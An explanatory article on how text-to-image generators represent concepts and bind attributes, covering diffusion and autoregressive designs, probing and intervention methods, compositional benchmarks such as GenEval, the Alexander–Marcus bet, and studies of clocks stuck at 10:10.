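# What image generators reveal about how AI systems represent concepts and combine attributes

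## How does an image generator turn words into a picture, and what could be read from it?

A text-to-image generator is a program, built from trained neural networks, that produces a picture to match a written description (the prompt). Developers train it on very large collections of captioned pictures, and how it handles words like "cube" and "red" comes from that training, not from definitions supplied by a programmer. This is why the generators interest researchers who want to know how neural networks represent the things people have names for. It also helps that the output is easy to check, since anyone can see which colour the cube in a picture is.

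The colour of the cube is harder to interpret. A generator that draws a red cube on a blue sphere may represent colour and shape separately and combine them on demand, or it may have produced the same pixels some other way. A generator that draws a blue cube may have failed for reasons that have little to do with how it represents blue. So researchers also train small generators on data they control, and read and alter the internal activity of large ones. Following this research requires some knowledge of how a generator works, and one example prompt, "a red cube on a blue sphere", is enough to explain it.

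### From the prompt to the pixels

The most common design is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until a picture remains. One example is FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual of a software library for diffusion models, lists FLUX.2's parts as a tokenizer, a text encoder, a denoiser, a scheduler that controls the steps, and an autoencoder that translates between pixels and a compressed form of the picture.

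The tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The seven-word example becomes seven tokens if each word is common enough to have its own. The text encoder turns these into vectors (lists of numbers), one per token. The vectors depend on context. The one for "cube" can differ between "a red cube" and "a green cube", so some of the combining may happen before drawing starts. FLUX.2's text encoder is a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025). *SeFi-Image* (2026), which describes a smaller generator with a similar encoder, gives the usual reason for using a language model, which is that it handles long prompts, counting and relations between several objects well.

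The denoiser usually works on a compressed version of the picture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder before the denoiser. Its encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder restores the picture from that grid with little visible loss. Most of the bits in a digital image record detail that people don't notice, and compression means the denoiser doesn't have to model them. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 × 128 positions.

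To train the denoiser, developers spoil pictures with noise and have the network estimate the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this recipe gives good pictures. Stable Diffusion 3, the subject of Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, uses a simple version of it, in which the noisy latent is

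zₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

where x₀ is the latent of a training picture, ε is a grid of random noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (nothing but noise). Ho and colleagues used √ᾱₜ and √(1 − ᾱₜ) as the two weights, with ᾱₜ shrinking towards zero over 1,000 noise levels. In its plainest form the training objective is to minimise the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c)‖²

where ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of the noise, c stands for the text vectors, and the bars with the square add up the squared errors over the whole grid. (The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 3 outputs an estimate of ε − x₀ instead, from which the noise estimate follows by arithmetic.) Nothing in this objective mentions objects or colours, let alone which colour goes with which object. The caption lowers the error only where the noisy picture leaves something open that the words can fill in, and any grasp of "red cube"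 has to arise as a by-product of that.

Generation runs the other way, starting from a grid of pure noise with no picture behind it. The denoiser estimates the noise, the scheduler removes a fraction of it, and the result goes back into the denoiser. The sample code on *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs' page for the downloadable version, sets 50 steps and describes 28 as a good trade-off. After the last step, the decoder turns the cleaned latent into pixels. The same prompt with different starting noise gives a different red cube.

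The network runs many times to make a single picture, so each of its layers produces a series of activity patterns. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work, which found that the picture's coarse structure forms in the early steps and its detail in the late ones. A claim about what a layer represents therefore also has to specify the step.

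One more ingredient, guidance, strengthens the influence of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, replaced the condition with an empty placeholder in a random share of the training examples, so that a single network learned to denoise both with and without it. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the sampler uses the combination

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − w · ε̂(zₜ, t, ∅)

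where ∅ is the placeholder and w sets the strength. At w = 0 only the estimate with the prompt counts. A larger w pushes the picture away from what the network would draw without any prompt. (Up to sign and scale, these noise estimates are estimates of the score, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image.) The price is variety, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes: the pictures match the prompt better and resemble one another more. This complicates the reading of output. Ten nearly identical cubes may reflect a high setting of w, and they are weak evidence that the network learned a narrow idea of a cube.

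### How the words reach the picture

Inside the denoiser, text influences the picture through attention, an operation that moves information between tokens. The picture takes part as tokens too. Stable Diffusion 3 cuts the latent into patches of 2 × 2 positions, so a grid of 128 × 128 yields 4,096 image tokens, next to the seven or so for the words. The formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) · V

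Each row of Q is a query, a vector computed from a token that receives information. K and V hold a key and a value for each token that supplies information, and d is the number of entries in a query. The dot product of a query and a key is a single number. Softmax turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one, and the receiving token takes in the weighted average of the values.

Ignoring the other words, suppose that a patch where the cube is taking shape scores 2 with "red" and 0 with "blue". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The patch takes in mostly "red" but also a little "blue", because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A real layer runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called attention heads, and each head computes its queries, keys and values in its own learned way.

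Denoisers differ in which tokens supply information and which receive it. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention layers to a convolutional network called a U-Net. In these layers, the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the text, so information flows only from the text to the picture. Each cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors, and nothing in the picture changes them.

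Esser and colleagues considered this fixed text representation a weakness. In their diffusion transformer, a denoiser built from transformer blocks, text and image tokens have separate weights but join into a single sequence for attention, so each kind can take in information from the other. *ConceptAttention* (2025) notes that FLUX.1 has the same general design. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) divides the attention map into four blocks: text to text, image to image, text to image, and image to text. The block in which image tokens take in information from text tokens serves the same function as the old cross-attention and remains the main way the prompt influences the picture.

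The change from U-Nets to diffusion transformers affects where to look for the combination of "red" and "cube". In a U-Net, the vector for "cube" stays fixed while the image patches draw on it. In a diffusion transformer, that vector changes from layer to layer and can take in information from the partly formed image, so the model may combine the two concepts in the text vectors or in the image patches. There are also more tokens to track. Language models take prompts wrapped in fixed formatting tokens, and *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that these compete with the words and the image patches within the same attention computation.

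### Generators that emit image tokens in sequence

Some generators predict a picture token by token, much as a language model predicts text, without using noise. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) counts the original DALL-E, Parti and LlamaGen among them. The design is still in use. In *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) described a generator of this type with about 30 billion parameters, whose weights the chip maker NVIDIA released in November 2026.

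*Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Halcyon, a family of image generators. Halcyon represents a picture of 256 × 256 pixels as 1,024 tokens, each one of 64,000 possible codes. After processing the caption, the model emits the tokens row by row, from top to bottom, and doesn't revise them. A decoder then turns them into pixels. A cube sitting on a sphere therefore gets most of its tokens before the sphere gets any, whereas a diffusion model works on both at every step.

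The same experiments also offer evidence about where a generator's knowledge of words comes from. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained Halcyon from scratch on about 100 million captioned pictures, without the usual pretraining on text alone. The version with 0.52 billion parameters reached a Fréchet distance of 48.0, against 63.3 for a larger LlamaGen model with a pretrained text encoder. (The distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better.) Adding text-only training to Halcyon did not help. *Lens* (2026), however, reports that a stronger language encoder makes a diffusion transformer follow prompts more faithfully. Both findings can be true, because the Fréchet distance measures overall resemblance to real pictures and hardly depends on whether the cube is red when the prompt asks for a red cube. Captioned pictures alone seem to be enough to connect words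 with images, but these results leave open whether they are enough for prompts with several objects.

### Concept, attribute, binding and compositional generalization

Researchers in this field often use "concept" loosely to mean any named thing that can vary between pictures, such as an object, a colour, a style or a relation. "Sphere" and "on top of" are both concepts. An attribute is a property of an object, such as the blueness of a sphere.

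Binding means attaching each attribute to the right object. If a generator draws a blue cube on a red sphere for the example prompt, it has included both colours, both shapes and the correct relation, and its only error is in binding.

Compositional generalization means correctly producing a combination that was absent from the training data, using parts that were present. For example, if a generator was trained on pictures of red cubes, red spheres and blue cubes but no blue spheres, and it draws a blue sphere on request, it has generalized compositionally. Commercial systems have such large training sets that it is hard to establish that a combination was absent, so much of the evidence comes from small models with known training data.

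### Three grades of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect is the generator's output. If a generator gets the example prompt right from many different starting grids, and also gets it right with the colours swapped, then the system as a whole distinguishes the two prompts. These results don't show where it does so or what form the distinction takes, and it may happen outside the network of interest. The system in *Lens* includes a module, the Reasoner, that turns a user's request into a detailed prompt before the denoiser starts, so a success may be partly due to the rewriting. Errors are just as ambiguous. If a prompt for a blue banana produces a yellow one, the network may represent "blue" perfectly well but be affected by a training prior, the tendency to draw what was common in the training pictures regardless of the prompt.

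A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a property from a network's activity. Researchers could record the activity at the cube's patches, at a chosen layer and step, for thousands of prompts, train a probe to name the cube's colour, and test it on new prompts. High accuracy would show that information about the colour is present in those patches at that layer and step, which a finished picture cannot show. Low accuracy would be less conclusive because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

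Even a perfect probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, pointed out that the probe and the network are separate models, and that early work largely assumed the network does use this information.

A probe can read a property from part of a model's activity even when the model doesn't use it there. Suppose a denoiser is given the prompt "a red cube on a blue sphere", and a probe reads the sphere's colour from the cube's patches with 99 per cent accuracy. An earlier attention layer copied "blue" to those patches, but no later layer uses it. If a researcher replaces just that part of the activity with its counterpart from a run on "a red cube on a green sphere", the picture still shows a red cube and a blue sphere. We therefore can't conclude from the probe's accuracy that the denoiser compares the two colours there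 to keep them apart.

We have reason to expect such leftovers in real diffusion models. Yeung and colleagues recorded activity in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every tenth step and found that a linear prediction from the previous recording explained 67% of the variance in the later ones. Much of what a probe finds late in the process may therefore have carried over from earlier steps.

Intervening on a generator's internal activity, by replacing it and seeing whether the picture changes, can show whether the generator uses the information in that activity, because changing unused information leaves the picture as it was. *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for intervening in the text encoder, the denoiser, the latents and the decoder. Users can set activity to zero, rescale it, corrupt it, add a direction to it, or carry it over from another model.

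Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and interventions in a small real network that counts objects in pictures rather than drawing them. They took a picture with two black shapes and a copy with one shape removed, and moved activity from one run into the other. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the objects' tokens with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but swapping those tokens had no effect on the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but swapping the tokens of an object that appeared in both pictures changed the answer from one to two. The pattern held across 20 pairs of pictures. So a weak probe result doesn't prove that a layer is irrelevant, and researchers who intervene only where probes succeed can miss layers that affect the answer.

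*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result for a model checking factual statements. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few features. Removing the features that affected both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that affected only the probe.

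Interventions have their own weaknesses. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) evaluates them on completeness, meaning that the change fully removes or replaces the target property, and selectivity, meaning that it leaves other properties alone. If a change is incomplete, a property that the network uses can appear unused. If it is unselective, it may alter the picture for reasons unrelated to the property, so careful researchers also make changes of similar size elsewhere for comparison. Results can also depend on the prompt. When Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to whatever a denoiser was drawing, it worked for the cartoon lion Simba in the early blocks of the U-Net, but worked best for the film pirate Jack Sparrow in the late ones. This shows that later layers respond to the added activity. To show that the network relies on the same activity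 when a prompt asks for spectacles, researchers would have to remove that activity while the network processes such a prompt and see the spectacles disappear.

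## What did the early failures on combined prompts show, and how many remain?

In 2022 OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, a diffusion model whose pictures looked so good that people began checking in detail whether they matched the prompt. Often they did not, and much of the later debate about what image generators understand goes back to these failures.

### The tests of DALL-E 2

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, wrote fourteen deliberately hard prompts and generated ten pictures for each. For five prompts, at least one picture was fully correct, but no prompt produced ten correct pictures. DALL-E 2 almost always drew every object if there were only two or three, and it generally drew a requested property somewhere, though sometimes on the wrong object. It was worse at drawing the relations between objects. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus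 holding the two ends of a rope, with the donkey's end in its mouth and a cat jumping over the rope. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none had more than one of the relations right.

Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, ran a larger test with much plainer prompts. They took 15 relations, eight physical (such as "on") and seven involving an agent (such as "pushing"), and combined each with five random pairs from a list of twelve objects and agents. They collected 18 pictures for each of the 75 prompts, 1,350 in all, and 169 people marked the ones that matched their prompts. On average, people judged that 22% of the pictures matched, with 17% for the physical relations and 28% for those involving an agent.

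Results varied widely within a single relation. "Touching" had the highest score of any relation, at 42%, but the score was 87% for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL-E 2 also drew "a spoon in a cup" easily but failed on "a cup on a spoon". Conwell and Ullman inferred that it succeeded because its training data had many pictures of spoons in cups, and that it had not learned "in" or "on" as general relations.

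The data-labelling company Surge AI expressed a common view at the time when it wrote that DALL-E "merely acts like a bag-of-words model". A bag of words is the list of words in a prompt without their order. Taken strictly, this description can be tested, because a bag-of-words generator would draw the same mix of pictures for "a red cube on a blue sphere" and "a blue cube on a red sphere", which contain the same words. Leaving aside pictures that contain both scenes, each picture could be right for at most one of the prompts, so the two success rates couldn't add up to more than 100%.

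Neither study was built around swapped pairs like this. The spoon and cup prompts come close, but the preposition changes too. A generator could also have low success on single prompts if it processes word order but still defaults to arrangements common in its training data. The 2022 tests therefore showed that DALL-E 2 was unreliable with relations, but not why.

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested swapped pairs on DALL-E 3 in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. They first repeated the 75 prompts, slightly rewording a third of them because of OpenAI's content rules. For "on", "in" and "near", average agreement was above 80%, compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2. Then they reversed 30 prompts, for example so that a rabbit chased a tiger, and agreement fell. It fell most for "on", "in" and "chasing" and hardly at all for "near" and "touching",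 where the reversal doesn't change the meaning.

This looks like an effect of a training prior. However, when Fu and colleagues measured each sentence's likelihood with a language model, it had a correlation of only 0.09 with agreement. Either sentence likelihood is a poor guide to how common the picture is, or rarity explains less of the failure than the rabbit and tiger examples suggest.

### A bet on five prompts

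In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that AI would master this kind of composition within three years, as he recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. They agreed on five prompts and ten pictures per prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Robots could replace people in the pictures because some generators at the time refused to draw people.

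| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept 2022 | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 | Imagen 3, late 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting: man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: child rides a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert | no | no | no | yes | yes |
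| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holds a fox that wears lipstick | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Score | 0/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 (disputed) | 5/5 |

People disputed two of these scores. Alexander declared victory in September 2022, judging that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Surge AI then showed the pictures to ten of its raters, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split five to five on the best llama, which had something like a globe where the bell should have been. Alexander gave Imagen 3 a score of three, but another follower of the bet disagreed with him about the fox prompt and counted four. In June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right, and the judge named in the bet, the writer Gwern, agreed that Alexander had won.

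Alexander then tried a harder prompt, asking for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. He compares this to a person who hears a long instruction once and can't keep all of it in mind, though he admits he can't prove it. More broadly, he thinks "real understanding" is pattern-matching with deeper patterns, so the remaining errors are a matter of degree.

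In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but rejected the conclusion. He argued that success on five prompts doesn't establish a general ability, especially when the prompts have been public for three years and may have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row, once giving the person two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

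The rule of the bet favours Marcus's caution. If a generator gets a prompt right in a share p of its pictures, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each picture has a 10% chance of being right, at least one in ten will be right 65% of the time, and a generator with that rate on all five prompts would win the bet about 77% of the time. The rule is even weaker as a test of binding. Surge AI's raters noticed that DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the astronaut in some pictures and on the fox in others. A generator that picked the wearer by coin toss would put lipstick on the fox at least once in ten pictures 99.9% of the time. Marcus and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that best-of-ten is a reasonable measure for an artist who will choose one picture from the batch. It is weak evidence of what the network does reliably. The five prompts also included no swapped partners,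 such as an astronaut in lipstick holding a fox.

The final result was much stronger than the rule required, though. Alexander reports that GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. If that means the first picture for each prompt, a generator with a success rate below about 55% per picture would get all five right less than one time in twenty.

Contamination is harder to judge. Marcus points out that GPT-4o succeeded on prompts people had already discussed and did worse on new ones. But his new prompts were also harder, with more characters and with body parts in abnormal numbers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. GPT-4o also succeeded on a new prompt in his article that was about as hard as the old ones, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That success is hard to explain by memorised prompts, though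 it is only one example. Settling the question would require many new prompts of graded difficulty, scored by the share of correct pictures.

### Scoring thousands of pictures

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is an automatic test of image generators with 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, one object in a given colour, one object in a given position relative to another, and two objects in different colours. A program writes the prompts by filling fixed templates with random choices from 80 everyday objects, eleven colours and four directions.

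Suppose the prompt is "a photo of a red bench and a blue cow". A detection network first outlines any bench and cow it detects. The scoring program then cuts out each object, paints the background grey, and uses CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to pick the best-fitting colour name. The picture is correct only if both objects are present and both colours match. For prompts about position, the program compares the centres of the two outlines and requires a minimum distance between them. The generator makes four pictures per prompt, and the score is the share that are correct, so one lucky picture has little effect. The program's verdicts matched human judgments 83% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 88% of the time.

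The first three rows below come from Ghosh and colleagues, and the last three from the Nucleus AI team's *Nucleus-Image* (2026), which describes an open diffusion transformer.

| Generator | Position | Two colours | Counting | Two objects | Colour | One object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
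| IF-XL | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| GPT Image 1 (high) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Nucleus-Image | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Single objects were never a problem. Scores for position rose most, from 0.04 to 0.85, but the improvement came late, since FLUX.1 dev, from 2024, still gets only about a fifth of the position prompts right.

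These scores can also be used to test whether a generator treats its prompt as a bag of words, which the 2022 tests left open. Because GenEval chooses at random, "a dog above a bench" is as likely a prompt as "a bench above a dog". A strict bag-of-words generator would treat the two alike, so on average it could get at most half of such prompts right. The same limit holds for prompts with two objects and two colours. The 2023 models score well below one half in both categories, so they could be bag-of-words generators, but Nucleus-Image's scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are above the limit.

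The description didn't quite fit all the older models either. Ghosh and colleagues found that IF-XL tended to put the first-named object on the left, whichever direction the prompt specified. Word order therefore did affect IF-XL's layouts, but in a way that had little to do with the prompt's meaning.

GenEval has become less reliable as a test. Its detector was trained on ordinary photographs, and *Echo-4o* (2025) reports that it often rejects a correctly drawn green hot dog, apparently because hot dogs are rarely green. In *EPIC* (2026), a language model rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and rated 190 of them correct. That audit covered only rejected pictures, so it can't show how many wrong ones GenEval accepts.

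*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with four people's ratings of 500 pictures from recent commercial systems. GenEval's scores correlated at −0.03 with the human ratings. The paper's own method reached 0.22, or 0.10 with unrounded ratings. An average over hundreds of pictures can still separate a score of 0.15 from one of 0.85, but a difference of a few hundredths between two current models means very little.

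### Harder tests and current systems

Researchers responded to the high scores with harder tests. According to *CCG Diffusion* (2026), T2I-CompBench++ has 8,000 prompts and adds shape, texture, depth and longer scenes. In *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues ran both T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval on six open models. The best of them, Infinity-8B, scored 0.58 for position in GenEval and 0.37 for two-dimensional spatial relations in T2I-CompBench++. How often generators appear to get positions wrong therefore depends a good deal on the test used.

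GenEval 2 has 800 prompts. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) says it uses GenEval 2 because the old test was saturated and developers may have tuned their models to it. A vision-language model answers a separate question about each requirement in a prompt, and the score can be the geometric mean of the answers, which drops sharply if one requirement fails. If three answers score 1 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.76 and the geometric mean is 0.47.

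GenEval++, introduced in *Echo-4o*, combines several colours, counts and positions in each of 280 prompts. *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on both GenEval and GenEval++. Janus-Pro-7B falls from 0.80 on the original to 0.25, and FLUX.1 dev falls from 0.66 to 0.31. The two models swap order, which suggests that part of Janus-Pro's lead on the original test came from skill at that test's kind of prompt. Marcus made the same complaint about the bet, and these scores are some evidence for it in this setting.

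In *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) went back to simple coloured shapes and had people check the pictures. They tested OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and two open models that they had trained further on such scenes. The best model satisfied 98% of requirements about single objects, such as including a red one. The best result on the hardest conditional requirements about several objects was 53%.

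The best model satisfied 84% of single requirements but only 20% of the prompts that combined several. Some of this drop would occur even if the requirements were independent, since six requirements at 84% each would all hold in only 35% of pictures. The rest may reflect interference between the requirements, or it may be noise, because Abraham and colleagues had only 25 satisfiable prompts for each number of combined requirements.

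In *GenOlympiad* (2026), Hu, Bell and Zheng collected 801 prompts specifically because they are hard, for instance 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro satisfied every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5 on 14.9% and FLUX.2 dev on 3.5%. OpenAI's systems have improved with each release, from 5.2% for GPT-Image-1. These are not failure rates for everyday use. They do show that Marcus's prediction is holding up so far, and also that the counterexamples have moved. In 2022 a cup on a spoon was enough. The prompts that now defeat the best systems mostly involve exact numbers, geometry, calculation or many requirements at once. (Some simple-looking errors persist as well, such as clock faces and objects in unusual colours, and they have their own explanations.)

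### Which part of the system got it right?

Users of commercial systems often can't see the prompt that the image model receives. OpenAI's software, for example, sometimes had GPT-4 revise a prompt before passing it to DALL-E 3. Few tests of commercial systems are as careful as the one by Fu and colleagues, who told GPT-4 to leave their wording alone, compared the final prompt with the original, and repeated the request until the two were identical.

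Hu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite their prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, without changing the image model. The share of fully correct pictures rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that require a calculation, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. A language model can work out which numbers the 23 dice should show and write them into the prompt, so the image model only has to draw them. On spatial and three-dimensional tasks, the share fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. The benefit also depends on the rewriter, since a second rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference overall.

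Language models also attempted the prompts by writing a web page whose code draws the scene, a method that uses no denoiser. GPT-6 Astra got 40.5% of the prompts right this way, more than any image model, though the results were less attractive.

Other systems check their pictures and try again. *RAISE* (2026) wraps a generator in such a loop and reaches 0.94 on GenEval. In Kim and colleagues' system, a single model draws the picture, lists the requirements, checks each one and repairs what is wrong. Their longest-trained version scores 0.59 on GenEval++ with its first picture and 0.69 after two rounds of repair. The first score is the better measure of how a generator combines "red" with "cube", because the second also reflects the model's ability to detect its own mistakes.

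It isn't clear whether the best-known commercial systems use a denoiser to generate images. Abraham and colleagues describe OpenAI's as predicting images in sequence, and note that Google has published too little about Gemini to classify it. The results for *Nucleus-Image* are easier to interpret because its developers released the weights, training code and data. But a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters encodes its prompts, so its score of 0.85 for position doesn't show how much the text encoder contributed before the denoiser started.

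## Do stubborn errors mean that the concept is missing?

Some generators that handle long and complicated prompts well keep making some simple errors. Many of them draw a clock at 10:10 when asked for one at 2:35, and rewording the prompt often makes no difference. Such a generator may still have a concept of 2:35, because a wrong picture can have at least three causes.

An image generator that fails to draw a clock showing 2:35 may lack the concept, so that nothing in the network can produce hands at those angles. Its training may also bias it towards 10:10 strongly enough to override the request, since advertisers have shown watches at that time for decades and the training pictures presumably follow them. Or the network may be able to draw the right angles but not in response to "2:35", because training never tied those words to a particular pair of angles.

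If the concept is missing, every way of asking should fail, including giving an example picture or changing the network's activity. If a prior is responsible, most errors should match the common default, and models with a stronger default should make more of them. If the wording is responsible, some other input should make the same weights produce the right picture. The causes can combine, since a weak link between words and angles does more harm when the default is strong. A missing concept is the hardest to establish, because there is always another way of asking to try.

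### Clocks at ten past ten

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 52 image generators available on Magnific, a platform that offers models from many companies. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks, and in the main test the clocks had to show 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The prompts described the clocks in the same way but varied the request about the time. Some gave no time, some gave it in digits, and some described where each hand points, for example "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3". The last version added a drawing of three plain dials with the hands in the right places.

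Two AI readers recorded the positions of the hands without knowing which model had made the image or what the prompt had requested. They agreed on 96% of the dials in the main test, and a third reader and Cazzaniga settled the rest. They read 1,799 images in total, including a pilot and a repeat on a second platform, Higgsfield. A clock counted as correct if its minute hand was within five minutes of the target and its hour hand within 0.6 hours.

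When no time was requested, 67% of the pictures from the 52 models showed all three clocks at 10:10. Cazzaniga then compared the four versions on the 20 current models, two of which couldn't accept a reference drawing.

| Request about the time | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no target | 69% |
| Digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
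| Same words plus drawn dials | 75% | 2% |

These averages hide large differences between models. With digits, 43% of individual dials were correct. If every dial had that chance independently, only 8% of pictures would have three correct clocks, far below the actual 34%. Some models nearly always succeed, and others never do:

| Model | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested | Correct pictures, digits | Correct pictures, words | Correct pictures, drawn dials |
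|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Krea 2 | 21 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Seedream 5 Pro has a stronger 10:10 default than Ideogram 4.5, yet it followed the digits better, and the repeat on Higgsfield gave the same result. In the repeat, Seedream drew 46 of 54 dials at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but got all 18 pictures right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Ideogram drew only 2 of 54 dials at 10:10 and got none of its 18 digit pictures right. The strength of the default therefore did not decide the outcome, and Ideogram's main problem seems to be turning the requested time into hand angles.

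MAI Image 2.5 set every dial to 10:10 until it received the drawing. Either a strong prior or a weak link from the words could explain this. Six pictures from the pilot show what a weak link can look like. In these, the models printed the requested time somewhere on the clock face, for instance in the date window, but still set the hands to 10:10.

### What the drawn dials prove

The drawing may have worked because the models copied it. It showed the correct angles in the correct order, and the prompt told the model to take the angles from it. A model could copy the angles without linking "2:35" to how a clock looks at that time. Some models also copied the drawing's style, and Cazzaniga notes that a flatter, simpler dial may be easier to draw or to read. He suggests further tests, such as attaching the same drawing without hands, or combining the drawing with digits.

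Copying pixels was not enough, though, because the models had to transfer the angles to objects that looked quite different from the drawing. The same drawing was used for wristwatches, wall clocks and alarm clocks, and the models got all three clocks right in 76%, 78% and 70% of these pictures. For MAI Image 2.5, this shows that the network can draw hands in positions other than 10:10, but not that it has a concept of 2:35 as a time. Krea 2 failed in every condition, so it may lack the ability, or it may be bad at using reference pictures.

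In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) replaced the digits with the angles of the clock hands. At 2:35 the hour hand stands at 77.5° and the minute hand at 210°, measured clockwise from 12. They turned each angle θ into the pair (sin θ, cos θ), which avoids a jump between 359° and 0°. A small network converted these pairs into two tokens in the prompt, one for each hand. They trained this network, together with small additions to the denoiser of Stable Diffusion 2.1, on clocks showing times from all around the dial.

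Before this training, four generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1, placed both hands within 6° of the target in fewer than 1% of pictures. Afterwards, the adapted model did so in 63–78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. So the generator's design doesn't prevent it from drawing clocks accurately. But the training also altered the denoiser and supplied the kinds of clocks that photographs rarely show, so we can't tell how much of the ability was there before. Güzelant and colleagues also added a training objective to discourage a binding error, in which the model sometimes drew the two correct angles but gave them to the wrong hands.

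### Reaching a picture without the right words

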